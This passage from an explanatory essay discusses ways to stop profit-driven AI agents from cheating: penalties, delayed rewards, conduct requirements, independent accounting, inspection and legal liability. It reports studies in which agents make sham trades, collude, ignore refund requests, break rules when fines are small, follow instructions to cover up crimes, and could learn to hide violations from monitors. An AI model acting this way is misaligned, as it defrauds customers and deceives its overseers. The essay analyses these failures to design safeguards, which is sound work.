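|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue target only | 3 of 3 | $34,514 | $187 |
| With a warning that an outside auditor will report such trades | 0 of 3 | $17,252 | −$2,065 |
| With a statement that such trades are fraud | 0 of 3 | $17,394 | −$3,896 |

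Adding either sentence stopped the fraud. Revenue halved, but most of the lost revenue was fictitious. If the swaps had brought in about $30,000 in every run, other sales had been only about $4,500, so real sales nearly quadrupled. The agents achieved this partly by selling coffee below cost, which the target still rewarded.

A written ban on collusion had little apparent effect in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). AI agents ran two firms that each decided how much of two products to make. The firms could raise their profits by dividing the market so that each dominated one product. Severe division appeared in 45 of 90 runs without a rule and in 40 of 90 with the ban, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with the ban than without it.

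These agents used older models than Astra, which may explain part of the difference. The forbidden act was also harder to recognise. A firm that makes mostly one product might just be making what it produces most cheaply, whereas a swap at about 33 times the price consumers will pay is plainly a sham.

The wording of a rule can also affect whether agents follow it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but had no environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified one charged $5,200. When the prompt said that the law required a certified supplier, ten of the models complied every time. When the prompt said only that the state had passed a regulation covering such purchases, compliance ranged from 100% to 19%, although that wording also made it less clear what the agent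 had to do.

A rule in the agent's instructions doesn't require an expert judge, because nobody scores compliance with it. For the same reason, the rule doesn't correct a profit score or a profit reward. If training rewards only profit, it will reinforce any profitable breach of the rule, and the model may learn that it can ignore such rules. El and Zou told their sales models to stay true to the product description, but misrepresentation still rose slightly after training.

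### Charging the agent for harm

An evaluator or developer could instead subtract the damage to other people:

adjusted profit = profit − estimated harm to others.

If the estimates were accurate, wasting less fruit would be the only one of the lemonade shop's four ways to earn another $100 that would still be profitable. But if the estimate for dumping included only $90 of the $150 it costs the neighbours, dumping would still appear to earn $10.

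Some harms are easy to price, such as an unpaid $2 refund. Pricing others, such as a false health claim, would require the kind of expert judgement that a profit objective was supposed to make unnecessary.

A simpler method is to deduct a fixed penalty whenever someone catches the agent. Suppose a dishonest act earns $100, the penalty is $400, and inspectors catch one act in five. If the agent keeps the $100 either way, its average gain is

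100 − (1/5) × 400 = $20,

so dishonesty still pays. It stops paying when the detection rate p satisfies

100 − 400p = 0, or p = 1/4.

At detection rates above one in four, the agent loses money on average. An owner who can't improve detection could instead raise the penalty above $500. Or she could keep the $400 penalty and also take back the $100 whenever she catches the agent. At the original detection rate, this would reduce its average gain to 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $400 = $0.

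Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested penalties in their simulated market. A program monitored how much each firm produced and issued warnings, followed by fines that started at 35% of a round's profit and could reach 100%. Severe market division fell to 5 of 90 runs. The evidence for enforcement is much stronger than the evidence for a written ban, but the program looked for the same production patterns that the researchers used to measure the result, so the firms might have learned to avoid those patterns while restricting competition in some other way. Their total profit fell by 16%, which suggests they hadn't fully replaced the gains from dividing the market, though the fines account for some of the fall.

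Penalties can also backfire. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that when day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. Some models respond similarly. Okamoto and colleagues added to their strictest rule that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, which was also what the agent could save by breaking the rule. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B's from 100% to 48%. Five of the twelve models still complied every time. Owners may therefore do better to state the rule without mentioning a small fine.

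During training, a penalty affects what the agent learns by lowering its reward, whether or not the prompt mentions the penalty, but the agent learns slowly from rare penalties. Suppose a dishonest act earns $100, inspectors catch one such act in 100, and the penalty is $20,000. Dishonesty then loses $100 on average. But in a batch of 50 dishonest runs, there is about a 60% chance that inspectors catch none of them, and the training algorithm would then reinforce the dishonesty. It would also reinforce any habit that makes detection less likely.

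Agents that can choose where they trade may avoid penalties. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents could join a group that punished free riders or one that didn't. Models trained for reasoning consistently chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the punishing group and cooperated.

### Waiting for refunds and repeat custom

Much of the harm from a misleading sale shows up later in the shop's own accounts, so a developer could wait before calculating the reward. Suppose the lemonade shop sells 100 drinks at $5 each by claiming that they prevent colds. Its profit that day is $400, compared with $100 if it had sold them honestly at $2. Over the next three months, half of the misled customers get refunds and none buys again, while each honestly treated customer would have bought three more drinks. That reduces the profit from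 the false claim to $150, compared with $400 from honest selling, so a reward based on the first day's profit would have reinforced the less profitable strategy.

Measuring profit after a delay keeps its main attraction, since the score still comes from customers. This works when profit is used as a score or a reward. An instruction can also name the later figure as the goal, but the agent would have to predict it. If the evaluator keeps counting refunds for three months after the last sale, the agent also has less reason to cheat customers in its final week.

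Delaying rewards has a precedent in banking, where British and European regulators make banks hold back part of senior bankers' bonuses for several years so that losses can show up before the money is paid. But bankers also have careers and reputations to protect, so the practice doesn't show how well delay alone would restrain an AI agent.

Waiting doesn't help if customers never discover the problem, as with many vitamin pills. The agent can also influence the evidence while the developer waits. In the Arena, Claude Opus 5 ignored customers' refund requests, so a score based on refunds paid would have made it look almost blameless. The developer should count refund requests instead, and someone other than the agent should collect them.

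The main drawback of delaying the reward is that training takes longer. With a three-month delay, a real shop can provide at most four rounds of training a year if each round has to finish before the next begins. A simulation can skip ahead three months in seconds, but its designers have to decide how many customers notice a false claim. If they guess too low, the delayed reward will still favour lying.

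### Conduct as a condition

These adjustments all leave the agent with a single score, so enough profit can make up for bad conduct. Suppose agent A makes $15,000 and tells three lies, while agent B makes $11,000 and tells none. With a charge of $1,000 per lie, A still scores $1,000 higher. An evaluator who treats honesty as a requirement would disqualify A, however much it earned.

Constraining a profit objective requires measuring conduct separately from profit. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023) placed agents in 134 text adventures, where they chose actions from a menu. It scored them for achieving goals and separately recorded deception, harm and attempts to gain power. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical restraints were the best at achieving their goals and behaved worst. GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between achieving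 goals and behaving well. The adventures were fictional and did not involve running a business, and their writers often made betrayal a good way to advance the plot.

Later tests are closer to real work. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) gave eight models 828 tasks, such as trading shares, setting wages and advising customers. The models acted through software tools, so the researchers could check their actions as well as their text. The models broke a rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions.

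Testing whether a model refuses bad requests isn't enough. In one test, all eight models refused every time users asked them to exceed a limit on how much of a risky asset they could hold. But when the agents had only a target for investment returns, two of the models exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of cases. In a longer test, some agents that followed the rules at first began to break them as their targets rose.

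A test that requires good conduct should also measure earnings, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Reporting both also makes it easier to interpret results like those of Claude Opus 4.8, which deceived people less than Opus 4.7 but also earned less. An owner could then choose between the two models.

The condition that a run with any lie gets zero is easy to put in an instruction or a score, but it is awkward as a training reward. If every run contains at least one lie, every run gets zero reward, and the training algorithm has no way to distinguish a run with one lie from a run with thirty. A developer could start with a looser limit and tighten it, or apply the condition to each decision instead of the whole run.

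Some rules don't need an expert judge. A program can check whether a wage is below the legal minimum, for example. Ling and colleagues used a language model to judge subtler misconduct, such as leaving out a fee or describing bad news too mildly. On a sample of 92 decisions, the model agreed with people 89% of the time. Agreement fell to 77% on overly mild wording, where the model tended to miss violations. An agent trained against that judge could learn to mislead people in the ways the judge misses.

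### Outside accounts and inspection

An owner can also make profit harder to fake by having someone other than the agent keep the accounts. Sugiura and colleagues gave their two Astra roasters a target of $8,000 in net income. Each agent sold the other a kilogram of green coffee that had cost about $7 for $12,000. Each then recorded a profit of almost $12,000 and listed the kilogram it had bought as an asset worth $12,000.

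These trades appeared in all three runs when nobody revalued the stock at the end of the period, but in only one of three when the simulation marked it down to a recent market price. The agents then began to manipulate the market price. Near the end, they stopped selling their best coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the rule would accept. A better accounting rule needs no expert once someone has written it, and it improves a score or a reward equally well, but a capable agent may find another loophole.

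Inspectors can read an agent's messages and reasoning as well as its accounts. Okamoto and colleagues found that in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the agent mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning. A simple search for the rule's name would therefore flag most of them. The search may stop working if developers penalise what it finds, because a model could learn to break the rule without mentioning it.

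The records also have to be stored where the agent can't change them. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models that had instructions to protect a company's profitability, in a scenario about covering up fraud and violent crime. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments, while four resisted. The inspector should not be another copy of the same model. Anthropic appointed a chief executive agent to supervise its shopkeeper agent, but both ran on the same model, and the chief executive approved most requests for leniency.

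Even complete records may not show why prices are high. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained copies of a small language model to set prices against different rivals. The model learned to keep prices high against a rival that copied its last price, and to match price cuts against one that kept undercutting it. When each trained model played against its own copy, both pairs could earn the profits of a cartel. Only the model trained against the undercutting rival punished a price cut, and only in four of nine training runs.

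To test whether high prices depended on the threat of punishment or on agents misreading the market, Tran and Yu copied a running market and forced one agent to cut its price by 10% for a single round. If the other agent cuts its price by more than an ordinary competitor would, and the first agent loses money from its cut, the high prices depend on punishment. The agents' notes were a poor substitute for this test, since most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. An inspector needs to know which cause is at work because the two need different remedies. Nobody could run this test on human managers, because their memories and circumstances can't be copied.

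### Making the owner pay

Legal liability gives the owner a reason to use the other remedies. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement discounts. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, a shop owner would have to honour a refund that her agent promised, even if she never saw the message.

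Price-fixing is harder to deal with, but some newer laws address pricing software directly. Since January 2026, California has banned using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The term covers a method that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Since the same date, the state has also banned coercing another business into adopting such an algorithm's prices. New York has restricted landlords' use of software that coordinates rents.

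Two shops using the same model to track each other's prices might fall under California's definition, but shops using different models might not, even if their agents behaved identically. The law also doesn't cover agents that learn to keep prices high without any agreement or coercion, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did.

A harmed customer might want to sue the model's developer instead of a small shop. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover software in products sold after 9 December 2026, mainly apply to injury, damaged property and lost data. They wouldn't help someone who had overpaid for water or never received a refund.

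Liability relies on expert judges, but they rule only on the cases that reach court. It also comes too late to serve as a training reward, since a court may decide a case long after the model is obsolete. Like the fine for dumping waste, it works poorly against businesses too small to pay. Governments could require such businesses to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect an agent's records before selling its owner a policy.
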